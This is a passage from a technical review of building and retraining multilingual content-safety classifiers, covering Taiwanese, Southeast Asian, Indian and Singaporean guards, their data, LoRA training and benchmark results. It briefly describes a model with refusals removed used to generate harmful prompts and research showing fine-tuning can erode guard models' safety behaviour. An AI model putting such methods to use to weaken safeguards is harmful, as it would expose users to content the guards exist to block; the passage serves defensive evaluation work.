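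Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harm, while the other guards erred mostly by flagging safe prompts. A deployer needs to know which error its guard makes before adjusting the threshold. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on their own data, and it was competitive with far larger guards.

Another option is to translate every message into English and classify the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Bell and colleagues, which found that this worked better than multilingual toxicity classifiers for most low-resource languages. They also warn that some harmful content changes meaning in translation. The Hokkien term that Llama Guard 3 missed in Taiwan was written in characters chosen for their sound, so a translation could easily turn it into nonsense. The method is not yet practical for some languages. UbuntuGuard dropped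 Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi, because Google's translations scored close to zero.

### The right language in the wrong country

A classifier that supports a language may not fit every country where people speak it. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but all of UbuntuGuard's Swahili policies concern Kenya. AfriGuard's Swahili scenarios cover all three countries, but its Swahili annotators lived in Kenya. Its Hausa scenarios cover five countries, with annotators from Nigeria. A Tanzanian deployer can therefore infer from a good Swahili score that the classifier can read its users' messages, but can infer very little about whether it will apply Tanzanian norms.

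Zhao and colleagues treat French and Canadian French as separate settings with separate rules. A Nigerian deployer, by contrast, may need only one policy but has to test it in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

Better performance across languages doesn't necessarily make a classifier fit local definitions of harm better. CREST's larger version beat its smaller one in all eleven unseen languages, but scored 56.8 per cent to the smaller version's 69.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of region-specific examples. Both versions apply the definitions in NVIDIA's Aegis data, whatever the language and country, and neither takes a policy as input.

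Some harms depend on facts about the user's situation. Pakzad gives the example of advising a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy. Most safety policies would allow this ordinary advice, but it could expose the refugee to arrest or deportation. Translating a general policy would never produce a rule against it, so the deployer has to write one.

Other harms depend on local facts that a classifier cannot check. When Pakzad asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan has to appeal, the language models' answers varied between about 15 and 30 days, and guards without access to the law still rated answers as correct. At a conference in June 2026, 35 people compared guards with and without tools such as web search (*From Evaluation to Guardrails*, 2026). The two kinds agreed on 90 per cent of verdicts. Search exposed a factual error that the guard without tools had missed,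 but GPT-5 Nano rarely used search, so access alone is not enough.

### Code-mixing and informal spelling

Lemofouet and colleagues point out that code-mixing is an ordinary way of talking in Africa. Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and the mixture of Hindi and English common in Indian cities are ordinary speech too. Safety researchers, however, often study code-mixing as a way to trick a model.

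Kumar and colleagues tested guards on CSRT, a set of synthetic prompts that can combine up to ten languages. The F1 of MD-Judge, an older guard, fell from 91.2 per cent on the English versions to 50.0 on the mixed ones. PolyGuard fell from 94.1 to 88.6, and Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80. On a second set, PolyGuard scored 87.9 per cent in English, 83.0 on full translations and 85.1 on mixed text. Mixed messages can be easier to classify than those written entirely in a local language, presumably because some of the English words remain. But few people mix ten languages in one request, so neither result is strong evidence of how well a guard would handle messages from a Nairobi teenager who switches between Swahili, English and slang.

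Nonstandard spelling is a separate problem. Many people type Hindi, Arabic or Farsi in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, and many Yoruba speakers leave out the tone marks. The classifier receives different tokens from those it learned for the same words. Bansal and Mishra suggest that Icelandic did worse than other languages in Latin script because the model breaks its words into many small fragments, and the same may happen with romanised words. Machine translation normally produces standard spelling, so a test set made with it will hardly reveal the problem.

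The most direct check is to vary one thing at a time. For a Swahili service, a deployer could run these comparisons:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in verdicts suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Message in English or Swahili | English policy | The classifier understands one language better |
| Policy in English or Swahili | Swahili message | The translation is faulty, or the classifier reads one version better |
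| Kenyan or Tanzanian policy | Swahili message | The classifier follows the policy, if the two rules really differ |
| Standard, informal or mixed wording | Meaning and policy | The classifier depends on standard wording |

Native speakers should write the informal versions, because a language model asked for slang may produce a caricature. Using the same messages in both forms also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that a classifier catches 160 of 200 unsafe messages in standard spelling and 130 in informal spelling, where it misses 40 that it caught in standard spelling and catches 10 that it missed. Recall is then 15 percentage points lower for informal spelling, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 22. That difference is clear enough to act on, and a few native speakers can manage 200 messages.

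## Retraining the classifier on local examples

A classifier that never learned the local words or turns of phrase needs retraining. The deployer trains it on local messages labelled with the correct verdicts, adjusting its weights until it reproduces those verdicts. The computing is now cheap. Most of the work is finding and labelling the messages, and mistakes made at that stage are hard to detect afterwards.

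### Low-rank fine-tuning

Llama Guard 3 has eight billion weights, and adjusting all of them takes several large graphics processors (GPUs). A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, used it to build a guard for Southeast Asian languages. They write the change to one weight matrix as

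*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *AB*

*W* is the original matrix, with *h* rows and *h* columns. *A* has *h* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *h* columns. The rank, *r*, is usually small, such as 8 or 16. In Llama Guard 3, *h* is 4,096, so *W* holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many.

During training, software places each message in the classifier's usual template and computes the probability the classifier assigns to the correct verdict. It then adjusts *A* and *B* to reduce the loss, −ln(probability of the correct verdict). For an unsafe message, the loss is 1.61 if the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Shan and Yang exclude the message's words from the loss, so the model learns to judge messages rather than write them.

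### From Taiwanese posts to training examples

For *TWGuard*, published in April 2026, researchers at the laboratories of Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telephone company, retrained Llama Guard 3 on text from two public collections, one of conversations with an experimental Taiwanese chatbot and one of posts from the Gossiping board of PTT, one of Taiwan's largest online forums.

Because unsafe messages are rare, the team scored the texts with Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service and used the scores to choose which ones people should read. At least two annotators judged each selected text and settled disagreements by discussion. They followed Llama Guard's categories and marked a prompt unsafe only if a filter should block it. They marked merely controversial prompts safe because the language model could handle them.

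| | Chat prompts | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | about 25,000 | about 76,000 |
| Chosen by screening | 930 | 2,009 |
| Labelled unsafe | 48 | 621 |
| Labelled safe | 882 | 968 |
| Left out as unclear or outside the criteria | 0 | 420 |

This search found only 48 unsafe prompts among the 21,012 different ones the chatbot's users had sent. The forum therefore supplied 93 per cent of the unsafe examples, and a classifier trained on them might just learn to label forum language as unsafe.

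To balance the sources, the team started from the 882 safe chat prompts. A small language model with its refusals removed wrote three harmful variants of each, 2,646 in all, and annotators accepted 633. Because these variants resemble the safe originals, they also help the classifier learn the boundary between safe and harmful prompts.

The finished pool had 1,302 unsafe and 16,832 safe examples. About 7 per cent were unsafe, which the team considered close to the share in real chat traffic. They trained the classifier for about one pass over 16,267 of these examples, using a rank of 16 and one V100, a 2017 GPU model.

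### What the retraining changed

The team tested the classifier on the 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts described earlier, which it had kept out of training. It also trained two versions on smaller sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The error counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Training examples | Unsafe prompts missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
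| None (original Llama Guard 3) | 58 | 14 | 0.676 |
| 1,078, half unsafe, no generated prompts | 3 | 9 | 0.956 |
| 2,336, half unsafe, with generated prompts | 5 | 5 | 0.962 |
| 16,267, 7 per cent unsafe | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |

Nearly all of the gain in F1 came from the first thousand or so examples, about 535 of them unsafe, which is encouraging for a deployer with little data. Retraining on the full training set raised AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970, so it improved the ranking of messages, which changing the threshold cannot do.

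The last two versions used the same 1,168 unsafe examples and differ only in that the final one had about 14,000 more safe examples. The extra examples seem to have made the classifier less likely to flag prompts, although the counts are too small to be sure. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 messages, 1 per cent of them unsafe, the smallest version would raise about 1,675 false alarms and have a precision of 37 per cent. The full version would raise about 186 and have a precision of 83 per cent. But the full version's estimate is based on a single false alarm in 532 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, its precision would be just under half.

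About 69 per cent of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed were gossip questions, in which forum users make a point by pretending to ask something. One was how many more years it would take for homosexuals to die out, now that they could marry. The annotators recognised a wish to see a group disappear, although the prompt is literally a question about the future. Llama Guard 3 already had a category for hate, so retraining taught it to recognise a local way of expressing hate without changing the rules.

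Gossip questions were so common among the misses partly because of where the test prompts came from. The sizes of the training sets imply that all 633 generated prompts went into training, so the unsafe test prompts were real and probably came mostly from the Gossiping board. Customers of a bank in Taipei are unlikely to write to its chatbot the way people post on that board, so Llama Guard 3's miss rate of 44 per cent is a poor estimate for the chatbot.

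In strict mode, Qwen3Guard caught more of the harm but wrongly flagged harmless political prompts, as described earlier. One of those prompts asked the model to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. This is ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan, and the retrained classifier allowed it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest false positive rate of all the models, at 7.0 per cent. This does little to show whether rewriting the policy could have replaced retraining, because the team gave the model Llama Guard's policy rather than one written for Taiwan.

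### Harms that the test could not reveal

The test prompts came from the same pool as the training examples, so they share the same forum, annotators and screening. A high score shows that the classifier learned to reproduce this pool's labels, but not how well it would do on another Taiwanese service or on slang newer than the forum collection, which dates from 2019. The team acknowledges that it had no second Taiwanese dataset to test on.

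The most serious weakness is how the safe examples were screened. Annotators labelled only 1,850 texts safe, so at least 14,982 of the 16,832 safe examples had no human label. These counted as safe because two American moderation tools had given them low scores. Those tools presumably have some of the same gaps as Llama Guard. If both missed a Hokkien obscenity in improvised spelling, for example, the text would enter the training set as safe, and retraining would reinforce the error it was meant to correct.

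If one in a hundred of these unread texts were harmful, the pool would contain about 150 harmful texts labelled safe, alongside 1,302 labelled unsafe. The test would not reveal these errors, because its safe prompts went through the same screening. A classifier that passed a mislabelled harmful text would be marked correct.

A deployer can check for this by having local reviewers read a small random sample of the low-scoring texts. If they find no harmful texts in a sample of 300, probably less than 1 per cent of the low-scoring texts are harmful. It also helps to draw candidates from several sources, such as user complaints and a list of local slurs, so that the result doesn't depend on what a foreign tool can recognise.

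Retraining adapted the classifier to the local language and, to some extent, to local standards for what counts as harmful within each category, but it did not adapt the categories themselves. Annotators used Llama Guard's categories and left out texts that did not fit them, so harms missing from Meta's list could not become training examples.

### Translating a developer's labelled data

Labelling local text is slow, and several teams have avoided most of it by translating labelled English examples. In the simplest approach, Shan and Yang translated English prompts into nine languages with Google Translate. They then trained SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter language model for the region, on 14,800 examples, made up of about 1,480 distinct prompts in ten languages. F1 on their own test rose from 25.8 per cent to 98.1 per cent after training.

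That score is probably far too optimistic. All the safe prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the unsafe ones came from other datasets made for safety research. The model could score well by learning to tell the datasets apart. The test prompts in other languages are also translations from English, so they repeat the harms in the English data and include few local ones.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to make translated data more local. Their team at NVIDIA started with the company's labelled English safety data and processed it in five steps:

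1. A language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture.
2. A second model rewrote those examples for each target culture, still in English. A request for another joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men.
3. Four models labelled each rewritten example, and the team kept it only if the majority gave it the same label as the original.
4. Google Translate put everything into eight languages.
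5. Automatic filters removed poor translations and those whose label changed when software translated them back into English.

The resulting dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. On eight multilingual tests, NVIDIA's earlier English guard had an average F1 of 64.2 per cent. Training on plain translations raised the average to 81.7, and adding the cultural rewriting raised it to 82.8. Synthetic attack prompts and more filtering raised it to 84.2 in the final model. Most of the gain therefore came from training in more languages, and the cultural rewriting added only about one point.

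The third step may be one reason for the small gain. Joshi and colleagues treat a changed label as an error, which it often is. But if a request is harmless in the United States and offensive in Thailand, its label should change when a model rewrites it for Thailand. The filter discards these examples, which a Thai deployer needs most. The dataset also keeps NVIDIA's taxonomy, which the paper acknowledges may miss harm categories specific to a culture.

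The Taiwanese test included the finished NVIDIA model, which had trained on 37,335 Mandarin examples. Its false positive rate was below 1 per cent, but its F1 was lower than that of the locally retrained classifier, which the test favours for the reasons above. Still, Mandarin vocabulary varies by region. The word *xífù* usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often means "wife" elsewhere, and training data translated into standard Mandarin will not teach a classifier Taiwanese forum slang. Lemofouet and colleagues also note that naively translated training data made LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, less accurate.

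In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extended NVIDIA's dataset to ten Indian languages, with about 25,000 training examples in each. They translated the culturally adapted part from Hindi into the other nine, so the Tamil examples include material that a model had adapted for Hindi speakers. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 88 per cent on prompts, compared with 82 for NVIDIA's model. It also scored three points higher in English, so better knowledge of Indian languages can't explain the whole difference.

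Cultural rewriting again made little difference. Adding the adapted examples to the general ones moved F1 from 82.0 to 82.1 per cent on prompts and from 78.5 to 78.4 per cent on answers. However, the test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so a model that had learned Indian norms that differed from those labels would not have scored higher.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that their guard wrongly flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them. But their percentages fit a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe. The standard version has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so if they used it, at least 63 of the 263 prompts the guard flagged were safe. A deployer should measure false alarms again before using this guard.

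### Generating local examples from scratch

For their SEA-Guard models, Tasawong and colleagues instead had language models write new prompts about 53 subjects, such as food, festivals and politics, in the voice of people from particular Southeast Asian countries. A separate procedure then rated each text ten times on a five-point scale from safe to harmful and used the average to label it safe, sensitive or harmful. This produced about a million examples per language.

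Next, the team trained a simple classifier that counted words and ignored their order. They removed every example it could label confidently, because those examples probably taught a shortcut. Synthetic safe prompts, for instance, are often questions, while harmful ones are often commands. This left 870,000 examples per language. Any deployer can run the same check in an afternoon. If Shan and Yang had run it, a high score from word counts alone would have confirmed that their datasets were too easy to tell apart.

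Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 examples each. They rated 80 per cent as good and another 12 per cent as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8 per cent were badly written and wrongly labelled, and most of these were in Burmese. An average error rate can therefore be much lower than the rate in the smallest language.

SEA-Guard, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on more than 800,000 local examples per language, had an AUPRC of 61.7 per cent on prompts about breaches of custom in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 44.1 for Llama Guard 3. But Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which had no special training for the region, scored 59.4. SEA-Guard's slight lead suggests that prompts about custom are hard to classify even with training data on the subject, perhaps because the language models that labelled the data capture the relevant norms only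 roughly.

### How much data a deployer needs

In 2023, Inan and colleagues tested whether it is better to retrain a guard model or an ordinary language model. They trained the first Llama Guard and Llama 2, the model it was built on, with 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the training data from ToxicChat, which has about 10,000 examples in total. Llama Guard needed only 20 per cent of the training data, at most about 2,000 examples, to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. Llama Guard also did better when both had the same amount of data. Evidently, a guard model that has been trained on one definition of harm needs fewer examples to learn another.

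That advantage may be smaller today. Llama 2 could not produce verdicts in the right format before it was trained on safety data, but newer models can without such training. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 77.6 per cent on prompts, compared with 71.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3.

Tasawong and colleagues chose not to start from a guard model because they could not see its underlying policy and did not want to inherit unknown biases. A deployer who accepts most of the developer's definitions should still start from the guard model to benefit from its existing training, but one who wants quite different definitions has less to gain from that training and more of it to undo.

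| Project | Starting model | Training data | Human labelling | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TWGuard* | Llama Guard 3, 8B | 16,267 examples, or 1,078 in the smallest version | All unsafe examples | One V100 |
| Inan and colleagues, on ToxicChat | Llama Guard, 7B | At most 2,000 to match Llama 2 on the full set | All examples | Not given |
| Shan and Yang | SeaLLM, 7B | 14,800 in ten languages | No new labels | Two RTX 3090s |
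| Bramhecha and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B | About 25,000 in each of eleven languages | Mostly inherited labels | Two T4s |
| Joshi and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Dataset of 386,661 in nine languages, including test data | No new labels | Eight A100s |
| Tasawong and colleagues | Three models, 4B to 12B | 870,000 in each of eight languages | Check of 3,200 examples | Not given |

The number of examples matters less than how they were made. In Taiwan, about a thousand real local texts were enough for a large gain. SEA-Guard did not improve steadily when its synthetic examples increased from 200,000 to 600,000 per language, although a million did help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ConsistentGuard, which beat larger classifiers after training on 1,000 examples with a method that rewards written reasoning.

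Training on more languages improves the classifier, but the gains shrink. Joshi and colleagues tested on 17 languages, and F1 on their own prompts was 79.1 per cent with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. A deployer that needs to cover several languages could therefore start with four varied ones and spend the rest of its budget on local labels.

The labelling itself is affordable. The Taiwanese annotators judged 5,585 texts, including the generated ones, at least twice each. Two judgements per text, at half a minute each, would take about 93 hours. At the 18 dollars an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid their reviewers, that would cost roughly 1,700 dollars, excluding any time for discussion.

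Finding enough unsafe messages can be much harder. Only 5 per cent of the screened Taiwanese chat prompts were unsafe. To find 535 unsafe prompts, a deployer that had only chat logs with the same mix would need to screen about 234,000 different prompts and label about 10,400 of them. Few new services have that many prompts to screen. Forum posts and generated variants can supply the rest, as long as the deployer tests the classifier on real messages from its own service.

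### What retraining can damage

A classifier can lose old abilities while it learns new ones. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming case in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions and answers from Alpaca. Granite Guardian refused 85 per cent of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35 to 5 per cent.

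The test behind these figures is weak. It used 20 harmful prompts, so 85 per cent means 17 of them, and it searched the models' outputs for signs of refusal, although a guard model is supposed to return a verdict rather than refuse. The original Llama Guard 3 scored 5 per cent on this measure and rose to 15 per cent after the supposedly harmful training, which makes little sense if the measure captures how well a guard works.

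The training data was also very different from what a deployer should use. Alpaca's examples have no safe or unsafe labels and teach a model to answer questions, so a classifier trained on them may well start answering prompts instead of judging them. In some of Granite Guardian's results, the measured distance between its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. Forgetting alone would rarely produce an exact zero, so a numerical fault is a plausible explanation.

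A larger test of WildGuard gives somewhat better evidence of damage. Hossain and colleagues ran it on four sets of harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 3 judge the outputs. The share judged to be successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent after training on unrelated data. They were still testing a classifier as if it were a chatbot, but the result suggests that the training weakened something useful.

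The Taiwanese classifier, by contrast, improved on a test far from its training data. On ToxicChat, which is in English, its F1 was 64.5 per cent, compared with 53.8 for the original Llama Guard 3. The team took the lower figure from the Qwen3Guard report without measuring it again, but the 54.0 per cent reported with LLaDA-Guard is very close, so the gain is probably real. The classifier had trained on labelled examples in its usual format, which seems the most likely reason it kept its abilities.

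ToxicChat tests only some of the abilities a classifier could lose in retraining. Like the Taiwanese data, it consists of informal prompts from real users, and the annotators of both datasets worked in similar ways. Good results on ToxicChat are therefore weak evidence that the classifier still detects rare and serious harms, such as help with making weapons. The team also trained and tested the classifier only on users' prompts, so nobody knows whether it still judges a language model's answers as well as it did before retraining.

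The Taiwanese team does not describe repeating Meta's training on deleted categories, so retraining may also have made the classifier less responsive to policy edits. If every training example contains the same list of categories, the classifier may learn to ignore the list. A deployer might then improve the classifier's verdicts but unknowingly lose the ability to change them by editing the policy.

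### Keeping what the classifier already knows

The most direct safeguard is to mix examples of the original task into the local training data. Meta has not released the data behind Llama Guard, so a deployer needs a substitute. One option is NVIDIA's multilingual dataset, which is public and allows commercial use. Another is to label public prompts with the original classifier and train on those labels, which preserves its behaviour, including its mistakes. In either case, the deployer has to remove examples that conflict with the local definition of harm, or the training data will contain contradictory labels.

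Too much general data can dilute the local examples. In preliminary experiments, Tasawong and colleagues found that adding general safety data lowered their models' scores on local content, so they left it out. Their largest model still beat Qwen3Guard on general prompts, with an average AUPRC of 96.3 against 94.7 per cent, but scored slightly lower on general answers. A reasonable plan is to start with a small share of general data and add more only where tests show a loss on general content.

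Hossain and colleagues propose a safeguard within the training itself. They first run the original guard on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and find the directions in its internal activity that best separate the two groups. Training then minimises

*L*<sub>task</sub> + *λL*<sub>shift</sub>

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual loss and *L*<sub>shift</sub> measures how far the model's activity has moved along those directions. The weight *λ* increases when learning the new task would disturb them. With this penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after training was 75 per cent instead of zero, and 3.6 per cent of attacks on WildGuard succeeded, a lower rate than before any retraining.

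These results come from the same questionable tests, so the method needs a trial on real verdicts. It also protects only what its sample prompts represent. The success rate of attacks on WildGuard in the physical harm category rose from zero to 10 per cent under the penalty, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to a lack of such prompts in the sample. Because the penalty holds the old boundary in place, it may also hinder local changes that the deployer wants.

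Whatever the training method, a deployer should run a regression test, which compares the old and new classifiers on the same messages. Useful sets would include the following:

| Test messages | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts in every inherited category, with similar safe ones | The classifier no longer recognises harms that were rare in the local data |
| A language model's answers | It has become good at judging prompts only |
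| Each language that the service supports | It has improved in one language and become worse in another |
| Unsafe prompts with the violated category deleted from the policy | It has stopped reading the policy |

Rare categories need the most attention. Shan and Yang's data contained 145 English prompts on child sexual abuse and 87 on self-harm. With 5 per cent of the data used for training, the model would have been trained on about seven of the former and four of the latter, each in ten languages. If the classifier got much worse at either category, a single average over all categories would hardly change.

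Comparing the old and new classifiers prompt by prompt is better than comparing their totals. If each catches 190 of 200 unsafe prompts, the new one may still miss ten that the old one caught. A reviewer should read those ten, because they may all concern the same harm. The deployer also has to choose the threshold again, since retraining changes the scores.

LoRA makes it easy to reverse a bad result. The original weights stay the same, so the deployer can remove the correction and get the old classifier back. The deployer can also run the classifier twice on each message, with and without the correction, and block the message if either verdict is unsafe. This catches everything the original could catch, but it also keeps the original's false alarms. It therefore suits a deployer who wants to block additional local harms, but not one who wants fewer political discussions blocked.

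A correction fits only the weights it was trained with. When the developer releases a new version of the guard, the deployer has to train a new correction and repeat the tests, so it should keep the labelled examples and the annotators' instructions.

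## Building a classifier with a local taxonomy

The retrained Taiwanese classifier still used Meta's categories. A deployer that wants different categories can write its own list of harms, label local text with it and train a new classifier. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has done this twice, with LionGuard in 2024 and LionGuard 2 in 2025.

### Writing the list

The taxonomy in *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) builds on the categories of OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API and the first Llama Guard. It also reflects two official Singapore codes, the Code of Internet Practice and the Code of Practice for Online Safety. Its seven categories are hateful, harassment, encouraging public harm, encouraging self-harm, sexual, toxic and violent.

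All seven categories have a counterpart in at least one of the three commercial lists. Even public harm, which looks the most local, overlaps with Llama Guard's crime categories. It covers "vice or organized crime", a phrase that probably comes from the online safety code. Most of the local knowledge went into the labelling instructions, which explained offensive Singlish slang. For example, "Ceca" is the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India and also a slur for Indians.

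Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, used a new list with six categories, four of which have two levels of severity.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory remarks | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Explicit |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Action or suicide |
| Misconduct | Not socially acceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | No levels |
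| Violence | No levels | No levels |

The definitions are more local than their headings. Level 1 misconduct covers behaviour that people condemn even if it is legal, including swearing about a long queue. It is similar to the "taboo" category in SEA-SafeguardBench (Tasawong et al.), which covers acts that a country's law or culture forbids.

A local taxonomy can protect some residents less than a foreign one does. The hateful category covers eight protected traits, which the team took from Article 12 of Singapore's constitution and national guidelines on fair employment. Sexuality is not one of them, so the labelling instructions put derogatory language about gay people, which the first LionGuard counted as hate, under Insults. A slur against gay people is still labelled unsafe, but a deployer that blocks hate and allows insults, as a political forum might, would let it through.

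LionGuard 2 also has no equivalent of Llama Guard 3's categories for privacy, elections, intellectual property and specialised advice. That may suit the government's own services, but a hospital or a bank would need another classifier to cover some of these categories.

Other teams have also started from commercial lists. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues combined the categories of a public benchmark with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, then expanded them with the help of two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. Starting from existing lists saves work on harms that most countries recognise, but a team can easily miss a harm that no company has listed.

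### The first LionGuard

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on a popular Singaporean forum and three sections of Reddit. Few were unsafe, partly because moderators had already deleted the worst. The team therefore took 69,000 comments from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest.

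Three language models, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, labelled all 138,000 texts. Foo and Khoo also tried Llama 2 but dropped it because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. They trained the main classifier, which judged texts only as safe or unsafe, on the 99,597 texts where all three models agreed. The collection included only 82 texts labelled as self-harm and 101 as harassment.

LionGuard's AUPRC was 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for Llama Guard. The other systems are now out of date, and the test favoured LionGuard because the three models that labelled its training texts also labelled the test texts.

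The team also paid 95 local workers to label 11,997 of the texts, with three workers per text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe only 52.9 per cent of the time. The workers and the models were each unanimous on only 3,332 texts, or 28 per cent of the sample, and the two groups gave the same answer for 94.1 per cent of these. This high agreement is weak evidence about the contested texts, where a local definition of harm matters most.

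### How LionGuard 2 works

LionGuard 2 has only 0.85 million parameters of its own, because an existing model does most of the work of interpreting the text:

1. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns the message into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. GovTech does not retrain this model.
2. A small neural network processes the embedding.
3. The network returns scores for each of the six categories.
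4. A separate output gives one score for whether the message is unsafe overall.

For each category with two levels, the classifier gives two probabilities:

*p*<sub>1</sub> = P(Level 1 or higher), *p*<sub>2</sub> = P(Level 2), with 0 ≤ *p*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1

If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.3 for the hateful category, the message is probably discriminatory but probably not hate speech. A deployer can block only Level 2, or set a different threshold for each level. The constraint prevents the probability of hate speech from exceeding the probability of discrimination, which could happen with two independent classifiers.

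The overall score can contradict the category scores. On Singlish messages from RabakBench, a benchmark by members of the same team, LionGuard 2 flagged 10 per cent as unsafe overall but not in any category. Tan and colleagues kept the overall score because it made the classifier more accurate. A deployer that has to tell users which rule they broke might prefer to use the category scores.

The training set had 26,207 texts: 20,333 local comments, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. About 13 per cent were unsafe. Six people and six language models labelled a sample, and the team used a statistical test to choose the three models whose labels best matched the people's. Those three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled everything, and the team discarded any text that the models labelled differently.

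Local text was far more useful for training than public English data. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3 per cent, compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English datasets and 81.5 for one trained on both. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples to the Singlish training data made the classifier worse on Tamil messages, lowering its F1 from 50.9 per cent to 23.1. The team suspected that the translation model had softened or mistranslated toxic text.

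### Results on 17 benchmarks

Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2 on their own test set, twelve public Singaporean sets in four languages, and four general English sets. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, on six of the public sets.

| Test | LionGuard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 55.2 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 47.3 | 73.0 | 7.4 |
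| SGHateCheck, Singlish | 98.8 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 89.6 |
| SGHateCheck, Tamil | 64.5 | 72.1 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| BeaverTails, English | 73.7 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 65.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation set, English | 70.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

LionGuard 2 beat every other guard on the public sets in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. It also had the highest score on two of the English sets, but those two contain only unsafe prompts, so a guard that flags everything would score well on them.

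Much of LionGuard 2's lead over Llama Guard 4 on RabakBench comes from differences in taxonomy. RabakBench uses GovTech's categories, which include insults, while Llama Guard 4 has no category for ordinary insults and scored an F1 of 3.0 per cent on them. The scores were closer on categories that both classifiers have. LionGuard 2 scored 59.1 per cent on illegal acts and 48.8 per cent on explicit sexual content, while Llama Guard 4 scored 49.7 and 50.0 per cent. The comparison is useful to a Singaporean deployer who wants to block insults, but it is weaker evidence that LionGuard 2 is better at classifying Singlish. The category results also include no Level 2 score for LionGuard 2 on hate or self-harm, so they don't show how well it separates severity levels in the categories where severity matters most.

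Native speakers also wrote 391 difficult test messages in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 correctly classified 85.5 per cent of the Chinese messages and 79.5 per cent of the Malay ones, but only 40.7 per cent of the Tamil ones. Two thirds of the Tamil messages were unsafe, so flagging every Tamil message would have been much more accurate. Tamil is one of Singapore's official languages, but the classifier evidently works less well for its speakers than for Chinese or Malay speakers.

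In a pilot, the team retrained Llama Guard 3 on GovTech's labels. The retrained model had an F1 of 82.1 per cent on the team's own test set and 89.8 per cent on RabakBench's Singlish messages, compared with 82.9 and 85.8 per cent for the small classifier. A deployer can therefore teach a local taxonomy to an inherited guard model, and the result may be slightly more accurate than a small classifier. The small classifier's advantage was that it trained in a minute on an ordinary processor, while Llama Guard 3 needed 16 hours on an A100 GPU.

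GovTech runs LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, a platform for internal government applications, where developers can switch it on as part of a normal request to a language model. Tan and colleagues recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

### Classifiers from Korea, Qatar and Poland

The Korean internet company Kakao built its Kanana Safeguard classifiers on its own language model and released them for commercial use, which Kakao (2025) calls a first for a Korean company. According to Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, the main classifier covers hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and misinformation. A companion model, Siren, covers legal risks. It has a category for requests that minors should not make under Korea's Juvenile Protection Act, such as those about alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Its other categories are professional advice, personal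 information and intellectual property, all of which Llama Guard 3 also has. *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*, from the hosting service Featherless, describes the list as based on MLCommons and Korean law.

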